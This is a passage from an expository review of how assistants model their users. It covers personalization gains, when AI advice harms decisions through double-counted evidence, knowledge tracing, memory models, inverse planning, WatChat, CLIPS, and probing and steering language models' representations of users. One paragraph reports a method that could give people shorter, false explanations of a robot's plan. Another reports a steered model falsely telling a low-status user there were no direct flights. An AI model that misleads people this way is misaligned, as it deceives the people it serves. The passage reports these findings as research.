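One of their examples shows why the comparison with the best shared list matters. For two people who searched for "slr digital camera", the search engine's own ordering scored 0.38 on average, and the best shared ordering scored 0.97. Almost all the possible improvement for these two people would have come from a better shared list, which requires no knowledge of how they differed.

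Other searches produced much more disagreement, even among people who seemed to want the same thing. Three people searched for "Microsoft", and all said they wanted information about the company. Between them, they rated 26 of the 40 results as relevant, but more than one person chose only 6 of those 26. A job title or stated goal may therefore be too coarse to predict what someone will find relevant.

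A large potential for personalization does not guarantee a large gain. Teevan and colleagues built one personal ranking from the documents on people's computers, which scored 0.47, and another from the sites they had visited, which scored 0.53. The ordinary web ranking scored 0.57. A blend of the personal and ordinary rankings scored 0.59, so information about the user slightly improved a good general ranking but could not replace it.

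A hospital that copies this method could underestimate or overestimate how much its doctors' needs differ. Clicks suggested smaller differences between people than explicit ratings did, probably because people tend to click whatever is at the top. Inconsistent ratings can exaggerate the differences. Each person's ideal ordering scores 1 by definition, so if someone would rate the same results differently next week, that inconsistency looks like a need for personalization. The hospital could ask doctors to choose the most useful findings from the same old records twice, some weeks apart. Tailoring the screen is justified only to the extent that doctors differ more from each other than from their own earlier choices.

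Ratings also measure what people think they need, which may differ from what would improve their decisions. In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) study the decisions instead, reasoning that any information people use should show up in what they decide. They train one model to predict the correct answer from people's decisions alone, and another to predict it from those decisions plus the extra item. If an ideal decision-maker would do much better with the second model, the item contains information that people are not using.

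The researchers tested this with 421 people who estimated house prices, first alone and then with an AI's help. They labeled two of the six features of each house "Feature X" and "Feature Y" so that people could not interpret them. One AI used all six features. When its explanation highlighted the features that gave it information people lacked, people's average error was 6.94 percentage points lower than when they estimated alone. The reduction was 5.88 points with a standard explanation and 5.96 points with none.

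The researchers estimated what people lacked from other participants' guesses. This was a population model, so nobody's highlights depended on their own knowledge. A rule can therefore account for what readers usually miss without modelling each reader. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that they built the gap in people's knowledge into the task, so the benefit may be smaller where nobody has disguised the information. A hospital with records of enough past decisions could run the same calculation separately for trainees and consultants. If the same findings ranked highest for both groups, the hospital would have no reason to give them different screens.

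### When advice repeats what the user knows

Repeating something a doctor already knows can make her decision worse, as well as waste her time. Suppose she thinks there is a 20% chance of a clot, or odds of 1 to 4. A scan then multiplies the odds by four, to 1 to 1, or 50%. An AI that has read the same scan also suggests a clot. If she treats this as independent evidence, she multiplies the odds by four again and reaches 80%, although she has learned nothing new. Psychologists call this mistake correlation neglect.

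*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) analyses when a person would use AI advice so badly that the AI should stay silent. It divides the effect of the advice into the value its new information would have if the person used it perfectly, and a penalty for using it badly. When the penalty is larger than the value, the person would do better without the advice.

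In their main model, a person estimates a number and wants to minimise the squared error. The person and the AI each see some of the available clues. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. Precision measures how little an estimate varies around the truth. The model uses the precision of what everyone knew beforehand (τ₀), of the person's own information (τ_H) and of the AI's (τ_A). Someone who ignores the overlap has an expected error of:

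1/T + 2λτ_A/T², where T = τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A

Working alone, the same person has an expected error of 1/(τ₀ + τ_H). Comparing the two shows that advice makes the person worse off when both of these conditions hold:

λ > 1/2 and τ_A < (τ₀ + τ_H)(2λ − 1)

If the user already knows less than half of the AI's evidence, even a weak AI helps. Above half, the AI has to be precise enough for its new evidence to outweigh the double-counting.

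For example, two doctors might have the same precision, τ_H = 3, with τ₀ and τ_A both equal to 1. Without the assistant's estimate, each has an expected error of 0.25. The first doctor has already seen 80% of the assistant's evidence, and seeing the estimate raises her error to 0.264. The second has seen only 20%, and seeing it lowers his error to 0.216. So the assistant should show its estimate only to the second doctor. If the first doctor corrected for the overlap, the estimate would lower her error slightly, to about 0.247.

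To apply this result, an assistant needs to know how precise the user's own information is, how much of the AI's evidence the user already has, and whether the user allows for the overlap. Knowing the AI's accuracy alone is not enough. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) makes a similar point, that combining predictions well depends on when one party is accurate given what the other has predicted.

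Some of these facts may not need a personal model. Amin and colleagues argue that the overlap between the AI's evidence and the user's depends mainly on the field. If a better AI gathers more of the same kinds of evidence, the share that people already have stays roughly constant, so a designer could estimate it once for a whole department. This works only if the doctors in the department have seen similar evidence. A doctor who has spent the morning with a patient shares much more evidence with the AI than a colleague who has just started a shift.

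Trust in the AI also matters. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to choices between two answers and adds a measure of trust, β, which is 1 when people do not discount the AI's evidence. It finds that, for someone who ignores overlap, a more capable AI can lower accuracy only when λ > 1 − β/2. With full trust, the cutoff is again one half. Distrust can partly protect such a person, because giving the AI too little weight also gives less weight to the evidence they count twice.

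Kong and colleagues' data suggest that distrust may be the more common problem. They analysed 643 people who answered multiple-choice questions with help from GPT-4o or a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8b. The help raised accuracy by 21 percentage points, but people gave the AI's advice only about a quarter of the weight they should have (β = 0.285). At that level of trust, the cutoff for overlap rises to about 0.86. The overlap in these data was fairly small, so the researchers could not estimate precisely whether people allowed for it. More direct evidence of harm comes from a 2023 radiology experiment by Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues, which Amin and colleagues cite. Seeing an AI's predictions made radiologists' diagnoses worse in some circumstances, because they combined the predictions imperfectly with their own information. That supports withholding advice in some cases, but the exact thresholds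 still come from mathematical models.

A designer could also try to prevent the double-counting. Amin and colleagues suggest interfaces that separate the AI's new information from what the user already has. Sorting the evidence this way for each doctor would require a user model, but naming the source of each recommendation would not. If the screen shows "based on Tuesday's chest scan", the doctor can tell whether she has already considered that scan.

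## Building an explicit model of the user

Hospital record systems usually log who opened which result and when, so the assistant can check whether a doctor has opened this morning's scan. The log doesn't show how she interpreted the scan, whether she still remembers it, or what she is trying to do now. An assistant that needs to know these things has to infer them from her behaviour.

Psychologists and computer scientists have built explicit user models that do this for people's knowledge, memory, goals and mental limits.

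### What the user knows

The flashcard program that estimates a learner's ability and the difficulty of each fact uses item-response theory, which Georg Rasch developed for educational tests in 1960. It places ability (θ) and difficulty (b) on the same scale. In its simplest form, the chance of a correct answer depends only on the gap between them:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − θ))

If ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. If ability is one unit higher, it is 73%.

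A common way to revise both estimates after an answer comes from the Elo system for rating chess players. It compares the result (1 for correct, 0 for wrong) with the predicted chance, P:

new θ = θ + K × (result − P)
new b = b − K × (result − P)

K sets how far one answer can move the estimates. Suppose K is 0.4 and a learner correctly answers a question that the program gave them a 50% chance of getting right. Their estimated ability rises by 0.2 and the question's estimated difficulty falls by 0.2, so their predicted chance of getting it right next time is 60%. If the program had predicted 90%, each estimate would have moved by only 0.04, because a correct answer was already likely.

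*Three levels at which the user's cognition can be represented* points out that this update also spaces out repetitions. A correct answer widens the gap between ability and difficulty, so the fact no longer matches the learner's level and the program moves on to other facts.

To estimate how difficult questions are, the program needs many people's answers to the same questions. It can then predict how a new person will do from relatively few of that person's answers. In the hospital, such a model could estimate how likely a trainee is to interpret a swollen calf correctly, the kind of probability that Horvitz and Barry's measure of displayed information requires. But a single number for ability cannot show that a trainee is good at lung problems and poor at kidney problems.

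Bayesian knowledge tracing keeps a separate estimate for each skill. Corbett and Anderson (1994), in *Knowledge tracing*, introduced it for tutoring software. It assumes that a student either has or has not mastered a skill, and that the tutor sees only right and wrong answers. Each skill has four parameters, shown here with invented values:

| Parameter | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Prior mastery, L | Chance that the student already has the skill | 0.4 |
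| Slip, S | Chance of a wrong answer despite having the skill | 0.1 |
| Guess, G | Chance of a right answer without the skill | 0.2 |
| Learning, T | Chance of acquiring the skill at each practice step | 0.1 |

A correct answer can come from a student who has the skill and doesn't slip, or from one who lacks it and guesses. Bayes' rule gives the share of correct answers that come from students with the skill:

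P(mastery | correct) = L(1 − S) / [L(1 − S) + (1 − L)G]
= (0.4 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 0.36 / 0.48 = 0.75

The student may also have learned something from the problem, so the tutor adds the chance that someone who lacked the skill has just acquired it:

new mastery = 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.775

A wrong answer would have lowered the estimate to 0.04 / 0.52, or about 0.08, and the learning step would then have raised it to 0.17. With these values, a correct answer multiplies the odds of mastery by 4.5 and a wrong one divides them by 8. A wrong answer changes the odds by a larger factor because slips are rarer than lucky guesses.

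The tutor uses the estimate to decide when the student can move on. If it requires a 95% chance of mastery, two correct answers in a row bring the estimate to only 94.5%, so it sets a third problem. This calculation doesn't show whether students learn more as a result. *Investigating Knowledge Tracing Models using Simulated Students* (2021) notes that researchers had done comparatively little to test how well these models estimate mastery from a few answers and decide when to stop.

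*pyBKT* (2021) describes software that estimates the parameters from logs of past answers. But *More Accurate Student Modeling Through Contextual Estimation of Slip and Guess Probabilities* cites a finding by Joseph Beck that different parameters can fit the same answers equally well and still make the tutor behave differently. In the example above, if the guess chance were 0.5 instead of 0.2, the same correct answer would raise mastery only to 0.55 before the learning step.

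Some parameter values make no sense. For example, if the chances of guessing and slipping add up to more than 1, a correct answer lowers the estimate of mastery. *Properties of the Bayesian Knowledge Tracing* shows that requiring the model to behave reasonably rules out many combinations of parameters.

*Learning meets Assessment* (2018) explains that in the standard version of knowledge tracing, all students share the same parameters for a skill. Knowledge tracing therefore combines a population model of how people learn with a personal estimate of what one student knows. Two students who give the same answers get the same estimate, even if one learns much faster. The standard version also assumes that students never forget a skill and that mastering one skill has no effect on another. Some later versions relax these assumptions. *StanBKT* (2026), for example, includes a chance of forgetting.

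The hospital would find it harder to get the data than to do the calculation. A tutor sets questions and knows the right answers, but the assistant would have to treat a doctor's decisions at work as her answers. She may order an unusual drug because she knows something that isn't in the record.

### What the user remembers

A doctor who read a blood result at eight in the morning may have forgotten it by three in the afternoon. ACT-R, the theory of memory behind one of the flashcard programs, offers a way to estimate whether she has. It calculates the activation of a fact as:

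A = ln(t₁^−d + t₂^−d + … + tₙ^−d)

Each t is the time since one encounter with the fact, and d is the decay rate, commonly 0.5. Every encounter adds a term to the sum, and every term shrinks over time, quickly at first and then more slowly.

Activation then determines the chance of recall:

P(recall) = 1 / (1 + e^((τ − A)/s))

Here τ is the activation at which recall is 50% likely, and s measures how much activation varies from moment to moment.

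Suppose a learner met a foreign word 100 seconds ago and again 25 seconds ago. With a decay rate d of 0.5, the two terms are 0.1 and 0.2, so activation is ln 0.3, or −1.20. To test the word before its activation falls below −2, the tutor has to return to it within about 160 seconds. For a learner with a decay rate of 0.6, the limit is about 38 seconds. A small difference in decay rate between learners can therefore greatly change how soon they need to see a word again.

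Response times help the tutor estimate this rate because, in ACT-R, the time it takes to retrieve a fact is proportional to e^−A, so people are slower to recall facts that have faded. If we set the constant of proportionality to one second and ignore the time it takes to read and type, the theory predicts 3.3 seconds for a learner with a decay rate of 0.5 and 4.8 seconds for one with a rate of 0.6. Both learners may give the right answer, but the delay helps show which of them will forget it sooner. A single slow answer could also mean that the learner was distracted, so the tutor should adjust its estimate gradually.

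In a version of the theory that Pavlik and Anderson published in 2005, an encounter leaves a more lasting trace if the memory's activation is low at the time. Testing a word again after five seconds therefore does less for long-term memory than testing it when the learner is about to forget it.

*Three levels at which the user's cognition can be represented* argues that if a program estimates how fast someone forgets, it can also give that rate as the reason for showing a fact again. It couldn't offer that explanation if it only followed a general rule about repetition.

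This method needs the time of every encounter with a fact, and the accuracy and speed of the person's answers. A vocabulary tutor has this data because the learner does most of the studying inside the program. The hospital assistant would have a record of when the doctor opened the blood result, but not of a colleague mentioning it at lunch. It would also need to find out whether decay rates from word lists apply to a result that worried her. If they do, the assistant could show her the result again once she had probably forgotten it, instead of assuming she remembers everything she has read.

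### What the user is trying to do

Inverse planning estimates a person's goal from their actions. Planning starts with a goal and works out what to do, and inverse planning runs this in the other direction:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(goal) × P(actions | goal)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The assistant calculates the right-hand side for every goal on its list, then scales the results so that they add up to 1.

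To calculate the last term, the assistant needs an assumption about how people act on their goals. The usual assumption is that they tend to take cheaper routes but sometimes take expensive ones:

P(action | goal) ∝ e^(−β × cost)

An action's cost is the total expected cost of reaching the goal if the person starts with that action. The number β measures how reliably people choose the lowest-cost action. If β is zero, they act at random.

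Suppose a doctor opens a patient's record either to check his drug doses or to find out why he is confused, and the two goals are equally likely. Checking the doses takes four clicks if she starts with the medication list and six if she starts with the brain scan. The figures are reversed for finding the cause of the confusion. She opens the medication list. With β at 1, the probability that she would click there first is 88% if she is checking doses and 12% if she is investigating the confusion. The assistant's estimate that she is checking doses therefore rises from 50% to 88%. With β at 0.25, it would rise only to 62%, because a click reveals less about the goal of someone who often takes a longer route.

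The assistant could then bring up the patient's kidney function, which affects the right dose of many drugs. Unlike knowledge tracing, this method needs no history of the doctor's answers and can work from a single click. But somebody has to list the possible goals, describe the available actions and specify how much effort each action takes.

### Finding the misconception behind a question

The same reasoning can infer a user's false belief. *WatChat* (Chandra, Collins and colleagues, 2024) starts from a programmer's surprise at a program's output. The system looks for a misunderstanding of the programming language that would have led the programmer to expect a different output, then explains the point they misunderstood.

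For example, JavaScript sorts the list 3, 4, 11, 10 into the order 10, 11, 3, 4, because by default it compares numbers as text. It also counts positions from zero, so the item at position 1 is 11. A programmer who asks for that item may be surprised to get 11. If they expected 10, they think positions start at one. If they expected 4, they think JavaScript sorts by numerical value. If they expected 3, they have both misconceptions. WatChat asks which of these numbers they expected and explains only what they got wrong.

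To find these possibilities, Chandra and colleagues wrote an interpreter, a program that runs other programs, for part of JavaScript. They added 32 deliberate errors, each representing one misconception, that they could switch on or off separately. Each combination of errors is a possible mental model of JavaScript, so there are 2³², or more than four billion, possible models. The system searches for a combination that would produce a different output from real JavaScript. It treats all the misconceptions as equally common and independent, so it favors explanations that involve fewer of them.

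They built a second version for Git, a tool programmers use to track changes to their files, with 25 misconceptions taken from a textbook. This version also uses what the user did not do as evidence. In Git, creating a branch, a separate line of work, does not move the user onto it. Most people who create a branch switch to it straight away, so somebody who doesn't may believe that Git has already moved them, and the system gives that misconception extra weight.

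Chandra and colleagues compared the two systems with people and with a November 2023 version of GPT-4. They asked 25 people to explain surprising results to imaginary colleagues and collected 200 explanations across 11 scenarios. Four of the researchers judged whether each explanation was correct and which points it made, without being told who or what had written it.

| Source of explanation | Average length in characters | Incorrect |
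|---|---|---|
| People | 272 | 6% |
| WatChat | 297 | 0% |
| GPT-4 | 1,343 | 35% |

WatChat and the human explainers also changed their explanations when the programmer's stated expectation changed. In one case, with the program unchanged, both switched from explaining one JavaScript feature to explaining another, while GPT-4 tended to explain the same feature either way.

This is good evidence that a model of the user's beliefs can help an assistant choose what to explain, but weaker evidence against language models. WatChat could hardly give a false explanation, because it assembles its answers from statements that the researchers had written and checked. They also chose scenarios that suited the systems and did not try to find a better prompt for GPT-4, and newer models have since overtaken it. The judges may also have recognised GPT-4's answers by their length.

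More importantly, Chandra and colleagues did not test whether the explanations helped anyone learn. They measured how closely WatChat resembled people giving explanations. A programmer might learn more from a longer answer that also covers a misconception they haven't yet run into.

A system that models what somebody believes can also choose an explanation that works but isn't true. *Algorithms for the Greater Good!* (Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2018) describes a method that finds the facts a person needs to understand a robot's plan. If the explanation didn't have to be true, the method could pick a shorter, false one. The 147 people surveyed for the paper were divided on whether it was acceptable to mislead a teammate this way for the good of the team.

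### Combining actions with instructions

People usually tell an assistant only part of what they want. If a doctor says "Pull up the scan" and the patient has had five, the doctor's recent clicks may show which one she means. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) presents CLIPS, a system that combines evidence from what users say and what they do.

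CLIPS assumes that a person with a goal makes a plan for both themselves and the assistant. The person carries out their own part and may mention a few steps of the plan aloud. For each possible goal, CLIPS works out what such a plan would look like, then updates the probability of the goal:

P(goal | actions, words) ∝ P(goal) × P(actions | plan) × P(words | plan)

A planning algorithm gives the probability of the actions, and a language model estimates how likely somebody would be to use those words for a particular step of the plan.

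CLIPS leaves the assistant's own actions out of the calculation. If it counted them as evidence, an assistant that had been standing still might infer that the person's plan didn't require help, and so continue to do nothing.

CLIPS then chooses the action with the lowest expected cost across all the goals that are still possible. In one puzzle, a person asks it to unlock a red door when there are two. One leads to both of the gems the person may want, so CLIPS unlocks that door without working out which gem it is. In another, a person asks for one red key but needs two to reach the likely goal, and CLIPS fetches both.

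Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested CLIPS on 30 puzzles with keys, doors and four possible gems, and on 25 tasks in a simulated household, such as setting a table. They compared it with versions that used only the person's words or only their actions, and with an assistant that followed instructions literally. Plan lengths in the table are relative to CLIPS, so 1.26 means 26% longer.

| Method | Probability given to the true goal (puzzles / household) | Plan length (puzzles / household) |
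|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 / 0.63 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Words only | 0.55 / 0.37 | 1.26 / 1.33 |
| Actions only | 0.31 / 0.25 | 1.68 / 1.30 |
| Literal instructions | Does not infer goals | About 1.55 / 1.48 |

The researchers also showed the puzzles to 100 people, who gave the true goal an average probability of 0.67. Neither people nor CLIPS could have averaged 1, because some puzzles did not contain enough information to identify the goal. CLIPS's estimates correlated closely with people's, at 0.93. GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that could read images, gave the true goal an average probability of only 0.29, but it saw just the final frame of an animation that people could watch in full.

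The literal assistant follows a simple rule, "do what the person asked", so this is one case where a user model did better than a rule. But the comparison favours the model. The researchers wrote the problems to include ambiguous and incomplete instructions, which a literal assistant is bound to handle badly. The tests of helpfulness also used a simulated person who planned jointly with the assistant, which matches an assumption built into CLIPS. Real people may ask for things in an inefficient order or change their minds halfway through.

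### How much the user can hold in mind

The hospital might also want to know how many findings this doctor can keep track of. In *More Than Irrational*, Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026) describe a method for inferring a user's memory limit from their behaviour. So far, they have tested it only in simulation, with computer programs as the users.

Each simulated user has to navigate a T-shaped maze by remembering an object, such as a ball, in a room at the bottom and going to the arm of the T that contains the same object. The user's memory has one parameter, θ (unrelated to the ability parameter in item-response theory). At every step, each stored sighting of the object has a probability θ of disappearing. A user with a θ of 0 remembers perfectly, and one with a θ of 1 forgets at once.

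The simulated users make the best decisions they can with what they remember. With perfect memory, a user looks at the object once and goes straight to the right arm. At θ = 0.4, it stays to look several times, because a single sighting has only a 22% chance of surviving three steps. With four sightings of that age, the chance that at least one survives is 62%. At θ = 0.7, the user sometimes forgets on the way and goes back to check. At θ = 1, it guesses without looking.

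An observer who didn't know about these users' memories might think most of them were behaving irrationally. Zhu and colleagues infer θ from the differences in behaviour. Their method, nested particle filtering, starts with a set of candidate values and simulates many possible memories for each. After every move, it calculates how likely each simulated user was to make that move and gives more weight to the candidates that predicted it well. Inverse planning uses the same logic to infer a goal instead of a mental limit.

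The method recovered θ accurately from at most 100 steps, spread over several trips through the maze. The average error had fallen by 90% after 45 steps and ended at about 0.009 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the true value was 0.4, the method took a while to distinguish it from 0.6, because users with different limits can behave alike.

The researchers then trained an assistant to help these users, with a small penalty for reminding them of the object and a larger one for telling them where to go. No single rule about reminders would have suited all users, and the assistant learned to treat them differently depending on θ. It left users alone when θ was 0.3 or lower. It gave moderately forgetful users reminders and some direct advice, often just before they had to choose an arm. It gave users with a θ of 0.9 or more mostly direct advice, since they would have forgotten a reminder almost immediately.

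These results show that the method works when its assumptions are true. It used the same model of memory that had generated the behaviour, and the true value of θ was always one of the 11 candidates. It also had access to the layout of the maze and everything the user had seen. The maze makes memory unusually easy to observe, because the user's success depends on remembering one object.

A real doctor may reopen a blood result because she has forgotten it, but she may also be double-checking it or showing it to a colleague. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their memory model is probably too simple for realistic users. Nobody has yet shown that the method can recover a real person's memory limit.

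### What these models cost to build and run

Most of the effort goes into what people have to write in advance. For knowledge tracing, somebody has to divide the subject into skills, and the right division isn't obvious. *Learning meets Assessment* gives the example of addition, which could be one skill or two, single-digit and multi-digit addition. If a hospital treated "interpreting blood tests" as one skill, its estimate of a doctor's skill would mix her knowledge of kidneys with her knowledge of hormones.

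For WatChat, the authors read the JavaScript specification and marked whatever surprised them. They acknowledge that experts are poor judges of what beginners will misunderstand, and their Git system missed things that human explainers mentioned, such as the false belief that switching branches leaves a certain kind of unsaved change behind. Each of the two gaps they describe took about ten minutes to fix once noticed. An advantage of an explicit model is that a programmer can find the missing belief and add it in a line or two. But the authors noticed the gaps only because they had 200 human explanations for comparison.

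CLIPS needed separate work for each setting. In the puzzles, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues gave it four sets of action costs so that it could account for people who asked for more help than was efficient. In the household, they used one set and a more flexible model of what people say. A hospital would similarly have to set action costs for a click, a minute's delay or a call to another department.

Some user models need far more computation than others. Knowledge tracing needs a few multiplications per answer. The JavaScript version of WatChat can search its four billion mental models in milliseconds, because it translates the problem into logical constraints that a specialised program can solve. The Git version has to run the commands under one set of misconceptions after another, which takes up to 20 seconds on a laptop with 16 processor cores. That delay may be acceptable to a programmer who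 wants an explanation, but not to a doctor with one minute to read ten findings.

The memory model takes a lot of computation for a different reason. An exact calculation would have to consider every sequence of memories that the user might have, and the number of sequences grows very quickly over time. Particle filtering makes this manageable by following only a sample of them. But the researchers also had to train a simulated user in advance for each level of memory. This is feasible with 11 levels, but adding a second limit with 11 levels, such as attention, would require 121 simulated users.

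These demands explain why most such models cover only a small, predefined set of possibilities. CLIPS considered four possible gems or, in the household, 6 to 12 possible tasks, and it checked every goal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say this approach stops working when there are too many goals, plans and commands to list. They suggest concentrating on the most likely hypotheses and using language models to propose them. A language model can also write notes about a user without starting from a list, but there is no built-in rule for calculating how much to believe those notes.

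A short list of possible goals can make an assistant confident for the wrong reason. In the earlier example, the doctor's first click raised the probability that she was checking doses to 88%, because the only other goal on the list was investigating the patient's confusion. If she had opened the medication list to write a discharge letter, the assistant would still have assigned 88% to checking doses.

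## What language-model assistants already represent about users

If a language model can infer a user's goals from the conversation, designers don't have to list the possible goals in advance. Language models are trained on vast amounts of text in which people's age, job and expertise affect what they write, so they may learn how these traits relate to writing without anyone designing a user model.

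Researchers have looked for implicit user models of this kind both in the internal activity of language models and in their behaviour.

### Reading the user's age from a model's activity

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict something from those numbers, such as whether the user is a child. If the probe works on new conversations, the numbers contain information about the user's age.

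In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained probes on the open model LLaMa2Chat-13B. They needed many conversations with users whose characteristics they knew, so they had GPT-3.5 and LLaMa2Chat generate 13,900. In each, the model played a user with a given age, gender, education level or socioeconomic status.

The researchers added the unfinished sentence "I think the age of this user is" to every conversation about age and recorded the 5,120 numbers at the sentence's last token. The probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. The best probes were right 94% to 98% of the time on conversations not used in training. Accuracy generally rose in deeper layers, which the researchers took as a sign that the probes were not simply picking up the raw text.

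*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) tested how much the raw text alone reveals. Its classifier uses only counts of short sequences of words and letters in the same conversations, not the language model's activity.

| Characteristic | Guessing | Text-only classifier | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 25% | 98% | 98% |
| Gender | 50% | 92% | 94% |
| Education | 33% | 97% | 96% |
| Socioeconomic status | 33% | 96% | 97% |

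All four probe results are within the text-only classifier's margin of error. The invented users were supposed to reveal their characteristics, and a model playing a teenager, for example, may well mention homework. The probes' accuracy therefore doesn't show that LLaMa2Chat had inferred anything about its users. Nor does it show that the model had inferred nothing, because a probe can hardly improve on a text-only score of 98%.

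A better test would use conversations in which a classifier can't rely on obvious words. Garg describes such a test of probes that detect whether a statement is true. When researchers trained the probes on comparisons between numbers and tested them on Spanish–English translations, the probes were right 97% of the time, while a text-only classifier was right 49% of the time. To look for a model of medical expertise, the hospital could train a probe on conversations in which doctors mention their grade and test it on ones where only their questions show their expertise.

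Chen and colleagues also tried their probes on 19 real users. After six turns of conversation, the probes were right about age, gender and education 78% of the time on average. But all 19 had a degree, at least 17 were in the "adult" age group of 18 to 64, and 11 were women. Guessing "adult woman with a degree" every time would have been right at least 82% of the time. We can only pick that guess in hindsight, but 78% is still weak evidence in such a uniform group. Across all turns, the probes were also less accurate for women (59%) than for men (70%).

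Newer models do not necessarily do better when researchers ask them directly. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) asked Kimi K2.6, a recent reasoning model, to infer users' characteristics from conversations. Kimi's F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, was 58.6 for gender, compared with 49.8 for always naming the most common group. It scored slightly below that baseline for age (50.5 versus 52.8) and far below it for education (33.0 versus 59.7). A model's activity may still contain information missing from its answers, so the study also trained probes on two smaller models.

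### Changing the activity to change the answer

A probe can succeed even if the model doesn't use the information the probe detects. To test whether the model uses it, researchers can alter the model's internal activity and see whether its answers change. Chen and colleagues treated a probe's weights as a direction, such as from "adolescent" towards "older adult", and added a multiple of them to the activity in ten layers while the model wrote its answer.

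They did this for 30 questions per characteristic, choosing questions whose answers might depend on it, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. They generated two answers to each question, pushing the activity in opposite directions, and asked GPT-4 which answer suited which kind of user. GPT-4 matched them correctly for 93% to 100% of the questions, compared with 50% by chance. Some of the changes were harmful. When someone asked about travelling to Hawaii, the model at first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers set the user's socioeconomic status to low, it responded that there were no direct flights.

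This is much better evidence of a working user model than the accuracy of the probes. However, a strong artificial intervention shows only that the model can adapt to a type of user, not how often it does so without intervention. One observation from the study with real users suggests that it sometimes does. A man who had not mentioned his gender kept getting suggestions for dresses, and the dashboard showed that the probe had classified him as a woman. Although this classification was wrong, it apparently matched the representation of him that was shaping the answers.

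Chen and colleagues also trained a second set of probes on the end of the user's last message, without the added sentence about the user. These probes were slightly worse at identifying the user's characteristics, but pushing along their directions changed the answers more reliably. With the original probes, GPT-4 matched the changed answers to the intended characteristic on only 80% to 93% of the questions.

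*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses a finer method that traces an answer back to the individual neurons that contributed to it. In its dataset, a user mentions a fact about themselves, such as a love of lifting weights, and asks for a Wikipedia-style summary box that includes their gender. The researchers call this dataset relatively contrived because it forces the model to state a guess it might never have made in an ordinary conversation.

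### Tracking what somebody else knows

Stereotypes based on age and education are little help in working out whether a doctor has seen this morning's blood result. To do that, the hospital assistant has to keep track of what she has and hasn't seen. Psychologists test this ability in children with false-belief stories. A character sees someone put an object in one place, then leaves the room. While the character is away, someone else moves the object. The child has to say where the character will look for it.

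GPT-4 did well on many stories of this kind, but such stories are common in language models' training data, and small changes to the wording made some models fail. *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, March 2026) instead used a game in which the model has to act on what others know.

The model plays with a teammate against two opponents. It reads who enters and leaves a room and who moves which object between a bag, a box and a basket. It then learns which player must name the contents of one container. A correct answer earns that player's team one point. Before that player answers, the model can tell someone what a container holds, ask someone what it holds, or pass. Telling or asking incurs a half-point penalty, but passing does not.

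Suppose the teammate has to answer. If they left before the last change, they will name the wrong object, so telling them earns 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 points and passing earns nothing. If they saw the change, telling them still earns 0.5 but passing earns 1. A model that assigns probability p to its teammate knowing the answer should therefore pass whenever p is above one half. This is a simple example of the value of showing, since telling is worth the 0.5-point deduction only when the teammate lacks the information.

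Ackerman tested 28 models released since May 2024 on 26 scenarios, ten times each. He balanced the tasks so that always choosing the same action would succeed half the time. When the models had to answer immediately, those from before mid-2025 did no better than 50% on any task. The newest models, also answering immediately, matched the human players at tracking what others knew. Even older models did well at this when Ackerman let them reason in writing first, so their earlier failures were limited to immediate answers. The human comparison group was only ten people from online channels about AI alignment, and Ackerman used their results mainly to check that the game was clear and playable.

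Models still struggled with a task that required them to notice that something might have changed while they were outside the room, and to ask their teammate. Without written reasoning, no model did much better than chance, and only some succeeded with it. The hospital assistant faces this problem constantly, because it doesn't see the bedside conversations in which patients tell the doctor about new symptoms. If it treats the record as complete, it will underestimate what the doctor knows.

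### Having the information and using it

The typical mistake of the models that answered immediately was telling the teammate something the teammate already knew. An assistant that makes this mistake would show the doctor a blood result she already has.

Ackerman therefore tested whether the models lacked the information or failed to use it. He took models that had at least partly succeeded without written reasoning and asked them direct questions about the same scenarios. They were right 95% of the time about whether the teammate knew the contents, and 99.7% of the time about what a mistaken teammate believed. But they had chosen the right action only 64% of the time when they had to inform a teammate with a false belief and leave alone one with a true belief, so being able to say what a teammate believed was not enough for them to act on it.

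Anyone evaluating an assistant has to check what it displays. If the hospital asks the assistant "Has Dr Lee seen the scan?" and gets the right answer, the hospital still doesn't know whether the assistant will leave the scan off her screen.

In another version of the game, Ackerman replaced the story with an explicit list of what each player knew or believed. The share of correct actions in the same task rose from 64% to 97%. A language model can therefore benefit from a written user model even when it could have worked out the contents itself. But Ackerman supplied a list that was always correct, while an assistant has to write its own from incomplete evidence.

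### How an assistant keeps written hypotheses

Gena (2026), in *Mind Modeling*, proposes that assistants should do this by keeping several competing explanations of a person's behaviour. Her example is a robot that helps an elderly person with their daily medication. At the usual check-in, the person hesitates and doesn't mention the pills. A conventional system might record a tendency to skip medication. Gena's robot would instead write down three hypotheses, each with a level of confidence:

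- The person believes they have already taken the pills.
- They are unsure or have forgotten.
- They are avoiding the subject.

The robot then acts in a way that suits this uncertainty, for example by gently asking whether they have taken the medication. It uses the reply to revise its confidence in each hypothesis, and can also explain that it asked because of these hypotheses. Gena describes a framework and an implementation in progress, and says there is no empirical validation yet.

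The proposal leaves open how to calculate the confidence levels. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *User-Aware Active Knowledge Acquisition for Emotional Support Dialogue*, give a method that works for hypotheses in ordinary language. After each reply, their system instructs a language model to act as a user with the need that a hypothesis describes. It then calculates how likely the model would have been to produce the user's actual reply, token by token:

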